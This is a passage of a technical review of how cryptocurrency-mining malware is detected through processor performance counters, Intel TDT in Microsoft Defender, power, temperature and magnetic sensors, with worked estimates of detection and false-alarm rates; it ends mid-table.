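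According to Microsoft's product documentation, the mining detector is on by default whenever Defender Antivirus is running. However, Microsoft's *Defender CSP*, a settings reference for administrators, says that Microsoft controls the default through Defender's regular security updates and "will enable Intel TDT if there is a known threat". A supported PC may therefore have the detector without using it all the time.

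Administrators used to have a setting to turn Intel TDT on or off. Patch My PC, a company that makes software for updating computers, found that after a Defender update, Windows reported that the setting was deprecated and ignored attempts to change it. PCs without the update still had the setting, and Microsoft's reference guide still listed it.

The detector probably still exists in 2026, despite the loss of the setting. Patch My PC found that Defender's main program file still contained the code for starting Intel TDT and handling its readings, and neither Microsoft nor Intel had announced an end to the feature. Intel's product page lists Defender among the products that use Intel TDT to detect mining. However, administrators can no longer make sure that the detector is active on a particular PC. A detection with a label like Mehcrypt's would show that it was working, but a lack of detections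 could mean either that there were no miners or that the detector was off.

### Anomalous Behavior Detection

The mining detector identifies a known kind of calculation. Intel has also developed Anomalous Behavior Detection, which learns how a trusted program normally runs and flags departures from that pattern. Because this one-class detector models only normal behavior, it could in principle detect that an intruder had taken over Notepad, whether the inserted code mined Monero, ran a neural network or stole files.

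It monitors a program's control flow, the order in which the program moves from one piece of code to another. Intel's white paper on the system describes three sources of data:

- Processor Trace records the program's complete path through its code. The records are highly compressed, and decoding them takes a lot of computation.
- The Last Branch Record holds only the most recent jumps, which makes it cheaper to use.
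- PMU sampling records the program's position only occasionally, which costs the least but leaves the largest gaps.

During training, the detector monitors a program on a clean computer and stores the jumps the program makes between locations in its code. Suppose Notepad always goes from location A to B and then to C or D. If it later goes from B to X, the detector records a violation. X might be an unfamiliar location, or a familiar one that the program has never reached from B. Windows loads programs at different memory addresses each time, so the detector stores each location relative to the start of the file that contains it.

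One unfamiliar jump may only mean that the user has opened a rarely used menu. The detector therefore measures the rate of violations over a period and raises an alert if the rate passes a threshold. It can also add new behavior to its model after deployment. This reduces false alarms, but the detector may learn to treat an attack as normal, so Intel lets the security product approve or reverse the changes.

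Intel tested a prototype with Microsoft's Defender researchers. The prototype detected all six simulated attacks, whose targets included Notepad, Word and the Windows printing service. It also detected all three samples of real malware, namely Qakbot, Trickbot and Cobalt Strike, a security-testing tool that criminals often misuse. Most of the commercial security products Intel tried on the simulated attacks detected none of them.

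Nine attacks are too few to estimate a detection rate precisely. If the true rate were only 75%, all nine would still be detected about 8% of the time. Intel built one of the simulators to insert code such as a miner into other programs, but the results do not include what it inserted in the test, so they are evidence about detecting hijacked programs rather than mining.

Intel also measured violations during harmless use, and the average rate ranged from 0.0007 for the text editor Notepad++ to 0.0108 for Excel. The detector alerts only when violations pass its threshold, so these are not false-positive rates. Seven of the eight workloads stopped producing false alarms within four rounds of training. The eighth, PCMark10, a collection of performance tests that involved 151 applications, still produced a few until the tenth round. A real office also has many applications, and its employees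 use them less predictably.

Continuous tracing lowered scores on performance tests by an average of about 16%. Tracing only a short stretch once every 50 million instructions cut this to about 3%, and moving the decoding to the integrated GPU reduced it to about 2%. But tracing short stretches leaves most of a program's activity unexamined, and Intel does not specify which setting it used to detect the nine attacks, so the small slowdown and the perfect detection score may not have come from the same setup.

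The prototype ran without Hyper-V, Microsoft's software for running virtual machines, so these results do not cover computers that use it. The prototype also needed a separate model for each program. If an intruder installs a miner as a new program instead of hiding it inside a trusted one, the detector has no normal behavior to compare it with. Intel designed the system for products such as Defender, but Microsoft's documentation lists only memory scanning, mining detection and ransomware detection as the Intel TDT features Defender uses.

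### What the published tests measured

The figures that Intel most often quotes for Intel TDT come from a test of ransomware, malware that encrypts a victim's files and demands payment. For *Enterprise Advanced Security (Ransomware)* (2023), the British testing company SE Labs used 10 attacks from each of nine ransomware families and made two disguised versions of each, for a total of 270 attacks.

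| Test computer | Ransomware detected |
|---|---|
| Intel TDT with EDR | 97% |
| Intel TDT without EDR | 93% |
| Intel TDT with inactive EDR | 90% |
| AMD processor with EDR | 73% |

The first row combines EDR's software evidence with processor readings. Each caught some attacks that the other missed, which supports using them together. The results from the AMD computers show roughly how well the software performed without Intel TDT. Intel's product page describes the benefit as a 24% improvement, but the figure is the 24-percentage-point difference between 73% and 97%.

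Intel had an interest in the outcome and acknowledges that it commissioned the test. That does not make the results wrong, and SE Labs published its method. The ransomware results do not show how accurately Intel TDT detects mining, because it uses a separate detector for each. Ransomware reads, encrypts and rewrites files, often in a short burst, while a miner repeats one calculation for hours.

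SE Labs found no false positives, but it tested only 25 legitimate programs and websites. A detector that wrongly flagged 11% of such items would still have about a 5% chance of making no mistakes on 25. The test also concentrated on installing popular software. A fair test of a mining detector would also need to include long-running, demanding programs such as video encoders.

No comparable figures for mining appear to be public. Intel calls the alerts "high-fidelity" without giving a rate, and Menting quotes the ransomware results but has none for mining. The public evidence consists mainly of Microsoft's demonstration, the Mehcrypt case and the campaign involving YouTube videos. These examples show that the detector can work on real miners but give no information about the miners it missed.

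Defender's false alarms are probably rare, given how many PCs run it. If 100 million PCs each had one false alarm every ten years, Defender would wrongly report about 27,000 miners a day, and customers would probably complain. Microsoft therefore has a strong reason to set the sensitivity low or to require other evidence, such as it had in the Mehcrypt case, before blocking a program. Either choice would reduce false alarms but could miss some miners, particularly those that use the processor lightly.

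### AMD, Arm and Intel's newer detector

AMD and Arm processors also have performance counters, so a company could build a similar detector for them, but there is little sign that one is on the market for Windows PCs. Cramer wrote in *Intel vPro Security Drives New AI PC Innovations with the Security Ecosystem* that Intel had the only AI-based threat detection of this type on Windows computers as of March 2026. Cramer works for Intel, and the claim is narrow enough to exclude products that use a different method. Still, Defender's documentation describes this hardware feature only for Intel processors. On an AMD or Arm computer, Defender has to find miners through files, program behavior and other software evidence.

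Intel's newest version, TDT-DTECT, uses deep learning to analyze traces of the instructions a processor executes. Intel trained the model to interpret machine code more generally than Anomalous Behavior Detection, which learns the usual behavior of one program at a time. The model runs on the PC's GPU or its neural processing unit, a part of the chip designed for AI calculations. HotHardware reported that Intel introduced TDT-DTECT in 2026 with its Core Ultra Series 3 business processors.

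Cramer names CrowdStrike, ESET, SentinelOne, Symantec and Trend Micro as security companies that were evaluating TDT-DTECT, but does not name Microsoft. Intel expected the first commercial releases in the second half of 2026, starting with ESET, which was scheduled to present its version at that year's Black Hat security conference. Cramer promises earlier detection and "dramatically reduced false positives", but gives no test results for mining or any other threat.

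## How reliable are counter-based detectors outside the laboratory?

Intel and Microsoft have not published error rates for their mining detector, so the best independent evidence on how counters perform in ordinary use comes from studies of malware in general. Two large studies concluded that counters are a poor way to detect malware. Mining is easier to detect than most malware because a miner has to keep repeating a known calculation. That advantage shrinks on busy servers, and it disappears when the miner runs on a GPU and the detector monitors only the CPU. In a large organization, even an accurate detector can raise far more false alarms than correct ones.

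### A test of 1,924 programs

Zhou, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Hardware Performance Counters Can Detect Malware*, compared 962 harmless programs with 962 malicious ones from 35 malware families. They ran each program 32 times for one minute each, on Windows 7 computers with AMD processors. A testing tool pressed random keys and clicked the mouse in the harmless programs to imitate a user. After each malicious program, the computer reloaded a clean copy of Windows so that one infection could not affect the next recording.

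The researchers used physical computers because virtual machines gave different counts. When they ran two benchmark programs on both kinds of machine, no event produced identical readings, and for most events the readings were only weakly related. A detector trained on physical computers may therefore need new training data to work in a rented virtual machine.

The best classifier, a random forest, caught 78% of the recordings of malicious programs that were not in its training data, and 84% of its alerts were correct. Since the test contained equal numbers of harmless and malicious programs, these figures imply a false-positive rate of about 14.5%. A standard Windows 7 installation has 1,323 program files, so the detector would wrongly flag about 190 of them, which is far too many for a security product. Zhou and colleagues give a figure of 264, but they used the share of alerts that are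 wrong in place of the share of harmless files that trigger an alert.

The researchers' choice of events may have lowered the scores. They used seven harmless programs to pick, from 130 available events, the six whose readings they could condense with the least loss of information. They did not look for events that differ between harmless and malicious software. However, Abolhasani Zeraatkar and colleagues chose their events differently and still classified only 77 to 82% of samples correctly, so a better choice would probably not have solved the problem.

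Zhou and colleagues think the problem is more basic, because counters record what a processor does, and malware often does the same things as legitimate software. For example, ransomware and privacy software both encrypt files. Ransomware is harmful because a criminal holds the key, and performance counters don't record who holds it.

Researchers added ransomware to the text editor Notepad++ so that it encrypted one picture every five seconds. Five of the six classifiers tested never detected the altered editor. The sixth did, but about half of its alerts were for the unaltered editor, which is no better than guessing.

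In *A Cautionary Tale about Detecting Malware Using Hardware Performance Counters*, Zhou, Gupta and colleagues (2021) report the same scores from the same 1,924 programs as the earlier paper, so their results do not independently confirm it. They add that many researchers had since improved their methods, for example by testing on physical computers or designing special hardware. They also suggest that counters could help detect low-level hardware attacks.

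Even that more limited use is in doubt. In a cache attack, one program learns another's secrets by observing how they share the processor's cache. Kosasih and colleagues (2024) found in *Can We Really Detect Cache Side-Channel Attacks by Monitoring Performance Counters?* that most of the promising results for detecting these attacks were unlikely to carry over to realistic conditions, even though the attacks should affect the cache counters directly.

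### Errors in the counts

The same program can produce different counts each time it runs. *The Challenges, Pitfalls, and Perils of Using Hardware Performance Counters for Security* (Das, Werner and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 41 security papers that used counters. All 41 recommended them, but only four mentioned this variation, and none tried to correct for it. More than 45% of the papers in other fields, such as performance analysis and operating systems, advised against using counters.

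Das and colleagues measured counting errors on three generations of Intel processor. They ran 21 very short programs 100 times each and compared the counts with the correct totals, which they worked out from the code. In one program, a single instruction stored a byte of data a million times. The counter reported 253 instructions instead of 1,000,007, and 246 branches instead of zero.

There were two causes. The processor seems to have counted the repeated instruction only once. It also added one instruction and one branch to its counts for each of about 245 page faults, which are interruptions that occur when a program uses memory the operating system has not yet supplied.

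An error of 245 is large in a program this short but negligible in a miner that executes hundreds of millions of instructions every second. Das and colleagues warn that a variation of 1 to 5% can make a detector unreliable if it relies on small differences, but mining often produces large ones. In Lachtar and colleagues' simulations, mining Monero used about 65 times as many hashing operations per hour as the highest-scoring office application, so a 5% error would have made no difference.

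Mixing up the event counts of different programs is a more serious mistake. Some of the studies did not separate them at all. Others checked which program was running only when they took a reading, so they attributed events to it from whatever had run just before.

To measure how switching between programs contaminates counter data, Das and colleagues kept a processor more than 60% busy while they recorded malware. The operating system switched away from one malware sample 11,735 times in a minute, and they estimate that this contaminated about 15% of its data. Saving the counts at every switch raised the average F1 score for distinguishing malware from harmless programs only from 87% to 89%. Saving them helped more when the classifier had to identify the malware family, and for one family the F1 score rose from 62% to 94%.

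A mining detector has the simpler task of telling one kind of calculation from everything else, so moderate contamination should harm it less. Conti and colleagues also avoided this mistake by using perf, which can keep separate counts for each program.

### When the test data resemble the training data

Suppose researchers record 100 programs, half of them malicious, and each program produces distinctive readings unrelated to whether it is malicious. They record each program 32 times and use a random 90% of the recordings for training. The training data then contains about 29 nearly identical recordings of each program. A classifier can label a test recording by finding the closest match and copying its label, and score almost 100%. On 100 new programs, it would do no better than chance.

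The remedy is to split the data by program, so that all 32 recordings of a program go into either the training data or the test data. Zhou and colleagues tried both methods, first with a single split and then with 1,000 rounds of repeated splits. The table gives the F1 scores for four of their classifiers:

| Classifier | One split, by recording | One split, by program | Average of repeated splits, by recording | Average of repeated splits, by program |
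|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 84.8% | 81.3% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| Decision tree | 83.4% | 80.2% | 82.2% | 82.1% |
| Nearest neighbors | 83.6% | 80.2% | 82.3% | 82.2% |
| Neural network | 78.8% | 35.7% | 74.0% | 73.7% |

Splitting by program hardly changed the average scores. It mainly made the results less predictable, with the random forest's scores varying about 1.8 times as much from one repetition to the next. Zhou and colleagues emphasize the single splits, which make the loss in performance look considerable, but the neural network's score of 35.7% was far from typical.

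The near-copies apparently helped these classifiers little, either because recordings of the same program differed a lot or because different programs produced similar readings.

Mining experiments may overstate how well a detector handles unfamiliar software. Conti and colleagues recorded each program 50 times under controlled conditions, so the recordings of any one program were probably very similar. Their 550 harmless recordings came from only 11 programs and therefore amount to 11 examples for judging how the detector would treat unfamiliar software. A stricter test would be to leave one harmless program out of the training data, test the classifier on it, and repeat this for all 11. Even that would leave much uncertainty, because a detector that wrongly flagged one in five unfamiliar programs would still have about a 9% chance of passing all 11 tests.

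Detectors can also become less accurate on data collected after their training data. Faieq and Rasheed's weakest classifier missed three of 4,338 mining observations when they split the data randomly, but 1,458 of 7,182 when they trained it on earlier data and tested it on later data. Their random forest made no errors in either test, but it relied most on free disk space, which mining should barely affect.

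### Why mining is easier to detect than other malware

Zhou and colleagues' argument about intent is weaker when nobody on a network has permission to mine. Any mining is then a violation, regardless of who started it or why, so the detector only has to identify the mining. This applies to a growing number of networks. *MineShark* (Xi, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reports that regulatory bans on mining have given organizations another reason to look for it.

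The Notepad++ trick would also be much less useful to a miner. The ransomware could do serious damage by encrypting one file every five seconds, which was too little work to stand out from the editor's normal readings. A miner working that slowly would earn almost nothing, and if it ran at full speed, its activity would dominate the editor's counts.

New mining software is a smaller problem than new malware, since Conti and colleagues' classifier recognized unfamiliar Bitcoin miners. They argue that defenders would have some warning of even a new currency, because its algorithm must become public before the coins have any value.

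On networks that allow some mining, a detector can correctly identify mining and still raise a false alarm, so the defender also has to know which accounts and computers have permission to mine.

Other programs can also resemble miners. Lachtar and colleagues found this with cryptographic functions, and Mani and colleagues found it with compression and encoding. Conti and colleagues included video encoding and unpacking an archive, but no program devoted to hashing, encryption or creating compressed files, all of which a backup server may do for hours every night.

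How closely ordinary software resembles mining depends on the currency being mined. Bitcoin uses SHA-256, a general-purpose hash function that some password software also applies hundreds of thousands of times. Monero's RandomX should be easier to distinguish from legitimate work, because few other programs combine AES instructions, randomly generated code and constant reads from a large dataset.

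### Busy computers and GPUs

Conti and colleagues ran each program on its own, but a server may run hundreds at once. They suggest first checking the programs that use the most processor time, since miners usually use as much as is available. This would work well on an idle laptop, but on a server, legitimate databases and scientific programs may top the list, and a miner set to run slowly may be far down it.

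Keeping separate counts for each program solves only part of the problem, because programs still affect one another through the shared cache. A database can push a miner's data out of the cache, which causes extra cache misses when the miner needs the data again. The miner does incur these misses, so more accurate counting cannot remove them. Training data need to include miners running alongside other demanding programs. Monitoring many programs also takes computing power, and *CryptoGuard* lists this overhead among the main weaknesses of existing detectors for Linux cloud servers.

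Detectors that rely on processor counters are even worse at detecting GPU mining. The processor-based detector in *Overcoming the Pitfalls of HPC-based Cryptojacking Detection in Presence of GPUs* failed when Pott and colleagues moved the mining to a GPU. During GPU mining, the main processor mostly sends out work and collects results, so its counters record little of the hashing.

Adding GPU readings restored detection, and monitoring the whole system slowed it negligibly. Better training on processor counts could not have restored detection, because the missing information was on another chip. The same limitation applies to a neural network running on a GPU, since the main processor again does only a small part of the calculation.

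An intruder mining Monero has little reason to switch from the CPU to the GPU, because Monero's mining algorithm, RandomX, favors ordinary processors. A computer with a powerful GPU is still an attractive target for mining other currencies.

### Slower miners

An intruder can also limit how much of the processor a miner uses. Many miners limited this way run in short bursts. During each burst, cache misses per thousand instructions are about the same as for an unrestricted miner, so a detector that tracks each program separately may still recognize the miner.

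Mining is harder to detect when the detector counts events from every program on a core. Suppose a miner causes six cache misses per thousand instructions and the other programs cause one. The detector measures six if the miner executes all the instructions on the core, but if the miner executes only a tenth of them, the average is 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.5, which is close to normal.

Tekiner, Acar and Uluagac (2022), in *A Lightweight IoT Cryptojacking Detection Mechanism in Heterogeneous Smart Home Networks*, found that their detector was less accurate when miners used 10% of the processor than when they used 50% or 100%. Slowing down can therefore help a miner hide, but because the detector analyzed network traffic, the study doesn't show how much it would help against performance counters. Browser miners in the study often limited their processor use, while miners installed as ordinary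 programs tended to run at full power.

Conti and colleagues did not test slower miners. They assumed that an intruder wants to maximize profit and so would not give up any speed. But total profit also depends on how long the miner survives. If the chance of discovery is the same every day, the average total income is:

income = daily income at full speed × fraction of full speed ÷ daily chance of discovery

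A full-speed miner with a 50% chance of discovery each day lasts two days on average and earns two days' full income. At 10% speed, with a 2% daily chance of discovery, it would last 50 days and earn five days' full income, so slowing down would be worthwhile. If the daily chance at that speed were 10%, the miner would last ten days and earn only one day's full income, so the intruder would do better at full speed.

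Running a miner at a tenth of its full speed generally earns the attacker more only if it makes discovery more than ten times less likely each day. A detector that misses slow miners may still help the machine's owner, because a miner that slows to 10% to avoid detection uses less electricity and leaves more of the processor for other work.

### False alarms across a large organization

Suppose a company has 100,000 computers, 100 of which are mining. Its detector has a 99% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate, and it checks each computer once:

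- true alerts: 100 × 0.99 = 99
- false alerts: 99,900 × 0.01 = 999

Of the 1,098 alerts, 99 (9%) are correct. If an analyst needed 15 minutes per alert, investigating the false ones would take about 250 hours. The false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for half of the alerts to be correct.

A detector can reduce false alarms by raising an alert only after it flags several consecutive windows, the short periods it examines one at a time. This suits mining because a miner usually keeps running. If a detector flags 1% of harmless windows and 99% of mining windows, and its errors in different windows are independent, the chance of flagging a harmless computer in *k* consecutive windows is 0.01^*k*. The chance of flagging a miner in all of them is 0.99^*k*, which falls much more slowly as *k* grows.

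Real errors are rarely independent, however. Suppose that 900 harmless computers continuously run programs that look like miners, and the other 99,000 have a 0.1% chance of a random false alarm in each window. The first window still produces 999 false alerts, but waiting helps much less:

| Consecutive flagged windows required | True alerts if errors are independent | False alerts if errors are independent | False alerts if 900 computers always look like miners |
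|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 999 | 999 |
| 2 | 98 | 10 | 900 |
| 3 | 97 | 0.1 | 900 |

Waiting for more measurement windows before acting on an alarm filters out random errors but not persistent ones. A company can estimate how much waiting would help by checking how often a false alarm in one window continues into the next. It needs to do this on its own computers, because a laboratory test with 11 harmless programs may not include any that cause persistent false alarms.

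The table also covers only one set of windows per computer. If the detector examined a new window every 30 seconds, then even with independent errors it would produce three false flags in a row on the same computer almost 290 times a day across the company. Requiring five in a row would reduce this to about one false alert every five weeks. A miner running all day would almost certainly still trigger an alert. A miner that stopped whenever someone used the computer would interrupt the sequence, but it could still produce five flags in a row overnight.

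For persistent errors, grouping alerts by program helps more than waiting. If the same ten programs cause all 900 false alerts, an analyst has ten cases to investigate and can then tell the detector to ignore those programs. But ignoring programs by name would let malware like Mehcrypt hide in one of them. To catch it, the detector needs the kind of software evidence that Microsoft combines with its processor readings.

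## What do power, heat and graphics-card readings reveal about mining?

When a miner runs on a GPU, the main processor's counters record little of the work, but the GPU still uses electricity. Power meters, temperature sensors and magnetic sensors can therefore detect mining that the counters miss. The best published results come from a magnetic sensor on the outside of a computer's case, which detected GPU mining more than 98% of the time with few false alarms. Power and temperature readings are less informative on their own, because very different programs can use the same amount of electricity.

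### How calculation uses power

A chip calculates by switching transistors on and off, and each switch moves a small electric charge. Engineers call the power this takes dynamic power and estimate it as follows:

dynamic power = activity × capacitance × voltage² × clock frequency

Activity is the share of the circuits that switch in a typical clock cycle. Capacitance measures how much charge the circuits hold per volt, and it depends on the chip's design. A chip also leaks some current even when nothing is switching, so it uses some power whenever it is on.

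A program mainly affects the activity, but whoever controls the machine can often lower the voltage and clock frequency too. Because the formula squares the voltage, lowering each by 20% cuts dynamic power by almost half (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51).

Ethereum was the main currency for GPU miners until it abandoned proof of work in September 2022. Its mining algorithm, Ethash, spends much of its time waiting for memory, so miners slowed their GPU clocks to save power and lost little income. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware* lists an RTX 3070 mining at 117 watts, about half of NVIDIA's 220-watt rating for the card, and an RTX 3090 mining at 290 watts. A monitor that flagged only cards near their maximum power would have missed the RTX 3070.

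The formula also shows why one power reading cannot identify a program. At the same voltage, a program that keeps half the circuits busy at full clock frequency uses as much dynamic power as one that keeps them all busy at half that frequency. A detector needs more information, such as how the power changes over time.

### Why temperature blurs short events

Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, but the chip and its metal heat sink take time to warm up. A simple model treats them as a single block. If the power jumps to a new level and stays there, the temperature rises like this:

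rise after *t* seconds = final rise × (1 − e^(−*t*/*τ*))

The time constant, *τ*, is the time the block takes to reach 63% of its final rise. After three time constants, it has reached 95%.

*Enhancing Edge AI System Security with a Stacked Hardware Security Controller* provides realistic numbers for an NVIDIA L40S GPU. The idle card drew 44.6 watts at 29.8°C. Under a heavy load, its power jumped immediately to 348.9 watts, but the temperature took about 120 seconds to settle at 66.0°C, a rise of 36.2°C. If those 120 seconds were three time constants, *τ* was about 40 seconds. The model then gives these results for shorter bursts of the same load:

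| Length of burst | Rise in power | Rise in temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 304 watts | 0.9°C |
| 5 seconds | 304 watts | 4.3°C |
| 40 seconds | 304 watts | 22.9°C |
| 120 seconds | 304 watts | 34.4°C |

If the GPU alternates between one second of full load and one second of rest, its power swings by 304 watts each time, but its temperature settles near 48°C and varies by less than half a degree. NVML reports temperature in whole degrees, so the temperature readings would look almost the same as those from a steady load at medium power.

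Temperature readings also depend on the surrounding air and the fans. In this example, each extra watt eventually warms the GPU by about 0.12°C, so a room that is 5°C warmer raises the reading as much as another 42 watts would. If faster fans cut the warming per watt by a quarter, the fully loaded GPU would cool by about 10°C while doing the same work.

The L40S measurements seem to include an error of this kind. A program that rapidly accessed memory drew 237 watts, for which the model predicts about 53°C. The GPU reached 65°C, nearly as hot as the GPU drawing 349 watts, and was still warming after five minutes. It had started at 39°C, so heat from an earlier job or neighboring equipment may have affected the result. A monitor relying on temperature would have confused these two loads, even though they differed by more than 100 watts.

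Temperature is more useful for finding activity that lasts for hours, as mining usually does. A server that should be idle but stays 20°C hotter than identical servers in the same rack is worth investigating, although a broken fan could also be the cause.

### A GPU experiment without a real miner

The L40S experiment, published in November 2026, was meant to show that hardware readings can distinguish malicious programs from normal ones. The researchers collected 20 NVML readings ten times a second and compared six conditions, usually for five minutes each. The names in quotation marks are theirs:

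| Condition | Average power | GPU utilization | Core clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 44.6 W | 0% | 0 to 1,755 MHz |
| "Training" | 348.9 W | 99.7% | 1,478 MHz |
| "Inference" | Under 90 W | 0% | 2,520 MHz |
| "Proxy miner" | 87.2 W | 0% | 2,422 MHz |
| Copying data off the GPU | 33.6 W | 0% | 210 MHz |
| Rapid memory access | 237 W | 100% | 2,520 MHz |

The results support using several readings together. Utilization was almost the same for "training" and rapid memory access, but their power draw differed by 112 watts. The clock readings help explain why "training" ran more slowly. The card probably had to lower its clock to stay within its 350-watt limit.

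However, the experiment is not evidence about real mining, because the "proxy miner" did not compute any cryptocurrency's hash function. It ran the same matrix multiplication as the "training" program, with different scheduling. Its 0% utilization reading is also hard to explain, because NVML measures utilization in a way that should give a figure near 100% for continuous matrix multiplication. High clocks, modest power and no utilization could mean that the GPU stayed in a high-performance state while doing almost no work.

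According to the paper, this combination is characteristic of mining code that evades utilization readings. But real GPU miners generally keep the GPU busy almost all the time, and the cards in AnandTech's list drew between 117 and 320 watts. A detector that looked for 87 watts and no utilization would probably miss them.

The "inference" program was unrealistic too. It was a two-layer network with about 8.4 million weights, whereas a language model typically has billions, and it paused for 40 milliseconds between batches. If each weight took up four bytes, the network would occupy about 34 MB and fit in the GPU's 48 MB cache. The GPU would then not have needed to keep fetching weights from its main memory, which is much of what it does when a language model generates text.

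The "training" program only multiplied matrices and did not update any weights. Each condition appears to represent a single recording. Thousands of readings from one recording can show that the run was steady, but not how much the readings would change with another run, another card or a warmer server. The researchers compared averages and did not measure a detection rate or a false-positive rate.

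In earlier recordings, the supposedly idle GPU had shown 99% utilization because other people's jobs were running on it. The researchers had to reserve the GPU to get clean readings. A company that monitors shared GPUs usually can't reserve them, so it has to work out whose job caused the load.

There is better evidence that readings from inside a machine can reveal GPU mining. *Overcoming the Pitfalls of HPC-based Cryptojacking Detection in Presence of GPUs* succeeded at this, and Zou, Li and colleagues (2019) distinguished illicit from authorized work on four generations of GPU machines with more than 95% accuracy.

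### Identifying programs on supercomputers

Supercomputer operators have reason to want a detector that does not depend on the monitored machine's software. They give many outside users access to powerful computers, and some have used them to mine cryptocurrency. In 2014, for example, the US National Science Foundation caught researchers mining on one of its systems.

In *Catch Me If You Can*, Copos and Peisert (2020) tried to identify programs from the electricity used by a whole rack of 36 computers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. A single meter on the rack's power supply recorded the current 120 times a second. They ran 12 scientific test programs 50 times each, one at a time, but later excluded two that finished too quickly.

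Their detector divided each recording into two-second windows and examined four at a time. For each window, it calculated figures such as the highest current, how much the current varied and how quickly it rose and fell. A random forest then chose the program that best matched these figures.

The detector identified three programs with no misses or false matches, and three more with F1 scores of 0.89 to 0.95. It did much worse on the others. It recognized only 3% of the samples from a program called CG, and only 17% of the samples it labeled as IS, a sorting program, were actually from IS.

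The detector's failures are more relevant to mining than its successes. It did well with programs whose current followed a distinctive pattern, and poorly with EP, whose current stayed almost constant. EP ("embarrassingly parallel") consists of many independent calculations. Mining has the same structure, so it may also draw a nearly constant current. Mining's steadiness makes it easy to recognize in performance counters, but could make it hard to identify from a rack's electricity use. This is a guess, because Copos and Peisert did not test a miner.

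They also simulated a busier rack by combining recordings of other programs with the recording of the one they wanted to find. One program, MiniFE, used so much power that it could still be recognized with ten others running, with precision and a detection rate of about 93%. A miner on one of the 36 computers would contribute much less to the total power.

The method may be most likely to find a miner by flagging any job that does not match a known program. This is more practical on a supercomputer than in an office because 10 to 50 programs often account for 60 to 80% of a supercomputer's work. The remaining 20 to 40% could still cause many false alarms, and the experiment did not measure how the detector handled unfamiliar programs.

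In 2021, Köhler, Wenzel and colleagues applied the same idea to one IBM server in *Recognizing HPC Workloads Based on Power Draw Signatures*, aiming to schedule jobs more efficiently rather than to catch intruders. The server's own power readings were too coarse to be useful, so the researchers placed meters between the server and the wall socket and recorded the power 200 times a second.

Their classifier, which compared each new recording with the most similar one in its training data, identified six programs with an average F1 score of 98%. The score fell to 85% in a second test, where the programs used a different method to divide work among processor cores and the number of cores varied. The classifier again had particular trouble with IS and EP. An intruder can easily change how many cores a miner uses, so a detector would need examples of each setting.

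Köhler and colleagues ran one job at a time, used only the main processors and did not include a miner. Kimpson (2026) points out in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* that studies of this kind also assume nobody is trying to hide the work. The two experiments show that a meter outside a computer can identify many familiar programs, but they do not show that it can detect cryptojacking.

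### Detecting a miner with a phone

An electric current produces a magnetic field, so a sensor near a computer can follow changes in its power use without any electrical connection. The field around a long, straight wire is

field in microteslas = 0.2 × current in amperes ÷ distance in meters

A GPU can draw up to 30 amperes while mining. A wire carrying that current would produce a magnetic field of 100 microteslas at 6 centimeters, which is stronger than the Earth's, and 25 microteslas at 24 centimeters. The field around a real computer fades faster with distance because current returns to the power supply through neighboring wires, and the opposing fields partly cancel out.

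Gangwal and Conti (2019), in *Cryptomining cannot Change its Spots*, tested whether an ordinary smartphone could detect the magnetic field near a laptop's processor, using the magnetic sensor that many phones contain for their compass. They placed a Samsung Galaxy S5 near the processor of each of two laptops and took ten readings a second. An investigator could do the same with an employee's laptop without logging in to it.

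They recorded miners for 12 cryptocurrencies and 12 harmless tasks, including video encoding, web browsing, machine learning and two stress tests. Each laptop ran every program 30 times for 30 seconds. Before the tests, they measured the background field and subtracted it from later readings. For each new recording, their classifier found the most similar one in its training data, stretching or compressing parts of the recordings in time to get a better match.

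The classifier was about 86% accurate on both laptops. It caught 85% of the mining recordings on one and 87% on the other. Judging by the published scores, it also wrongly flagged roughly 10 to 14% of the harmless recordings. That rate would be far too high for a monitor that runs all day, but it might be acceptable for checking one laptop already under suspicion.

The performance counter study by Conti and colleagues included a laptop with the same processor model, an Intel i7-8550U, and achieved 99.9% accuracy. The experiments used somewhat different programs, but the gap in accuracy is large enough to suggest that measuring from outside the computer loses useful information. Ten readings a second capture only slow changes in the field, whereas performance counters count every event between readings.

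The phone's readings identified unfamiliar Bitcoin mining software with 94 to 97% accuracy. The method also worked on other laptops with the same processors, with scores at most 5.5 percentage points lower, but data from one processor model did not reliably identify mining on the other. The field weakens with distance, and Gangwal and Conti did not measure how far away the phone could be and still detect mining. They also acknowledge that slowing the miner or mixing it with other work could disguise its pattern, though this would reduce income.

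### MagTracer

*MagTracer* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2023) achieved much better results by taking 38,400 readings a second and looking for a specific frequency. The prototype cost about $40 and consists of a magnetic sensor that costs about $3, a converter and a Raspberry Pi (a small computer). It attaches to the outside of a computer's case and is not connected to the computer or a network, so an intruder who controls the computer cannot alter its readings.

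The frequency comes from how a GPU divides up mining. Each hash runs as a separate thread, and the GPU can hold only a limited number of threads at once. It therefore computes hashes in batches. Xiao and colleagues found that each batch produced a small peak in the magnetic field, so a steady stream of batches produces a signal at a predictable frequency:

frequency = hashes per second ÷ threads in a batch

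NVIDIA's GTX 1080 Ti, for example, has 28 processing units. Each unit has about 65,500 registers, which are small storage slots, and a mining thread needs about 80. GPUs handle threads in groups of 32, so each unit has room for 800 threads, and the whole GPU holds 28 × 800 = 22,400. At 33 million hashes a second, the GPU starts 33,000,000 ÷ 22,400 = 1,473 batches of threads a second. The sensor detected a clear peak at about 1,500 Hz.

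The currency an intruder will mine isn't known in advance, so MagTracer searches a range of frequencies, from 827 to 1,628 Hz for this GPU. Every second, it checks 75 short recordings for a peak within the range, measures how prominent and consistent the peaks are, and passes the results to a classifier. Limiting the search to each GPU's expected range reduced the average false-positive rate from 2.42% to 0.31%.

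A sensor needs to take more than 3,000 readings a second to follow a signal at 1,500 Hz, and NVML's power readings are much too slow for that. Xiao and colleagues got a clearer signal by measuring the current in the GPU's power wires directly, but they had to cut the wires. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the wires instead in their study of AI programs, *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026).

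The main test covered 14 GPU models from NVIDIA and AMD. The harmless programs consisted of 80 tasks, such as games, cryptography, video encoding and the training of neural networks, and 36 of them used more than 99% of the GPU. MagTracer detected 98.6% of the mining recordings, and its false-positive rate stayed below 0.7% on every model. Further tests, mostly on the GTX 1080 Ti, changed one condition at a time:

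| Condition | Mining detected |
|---|---|
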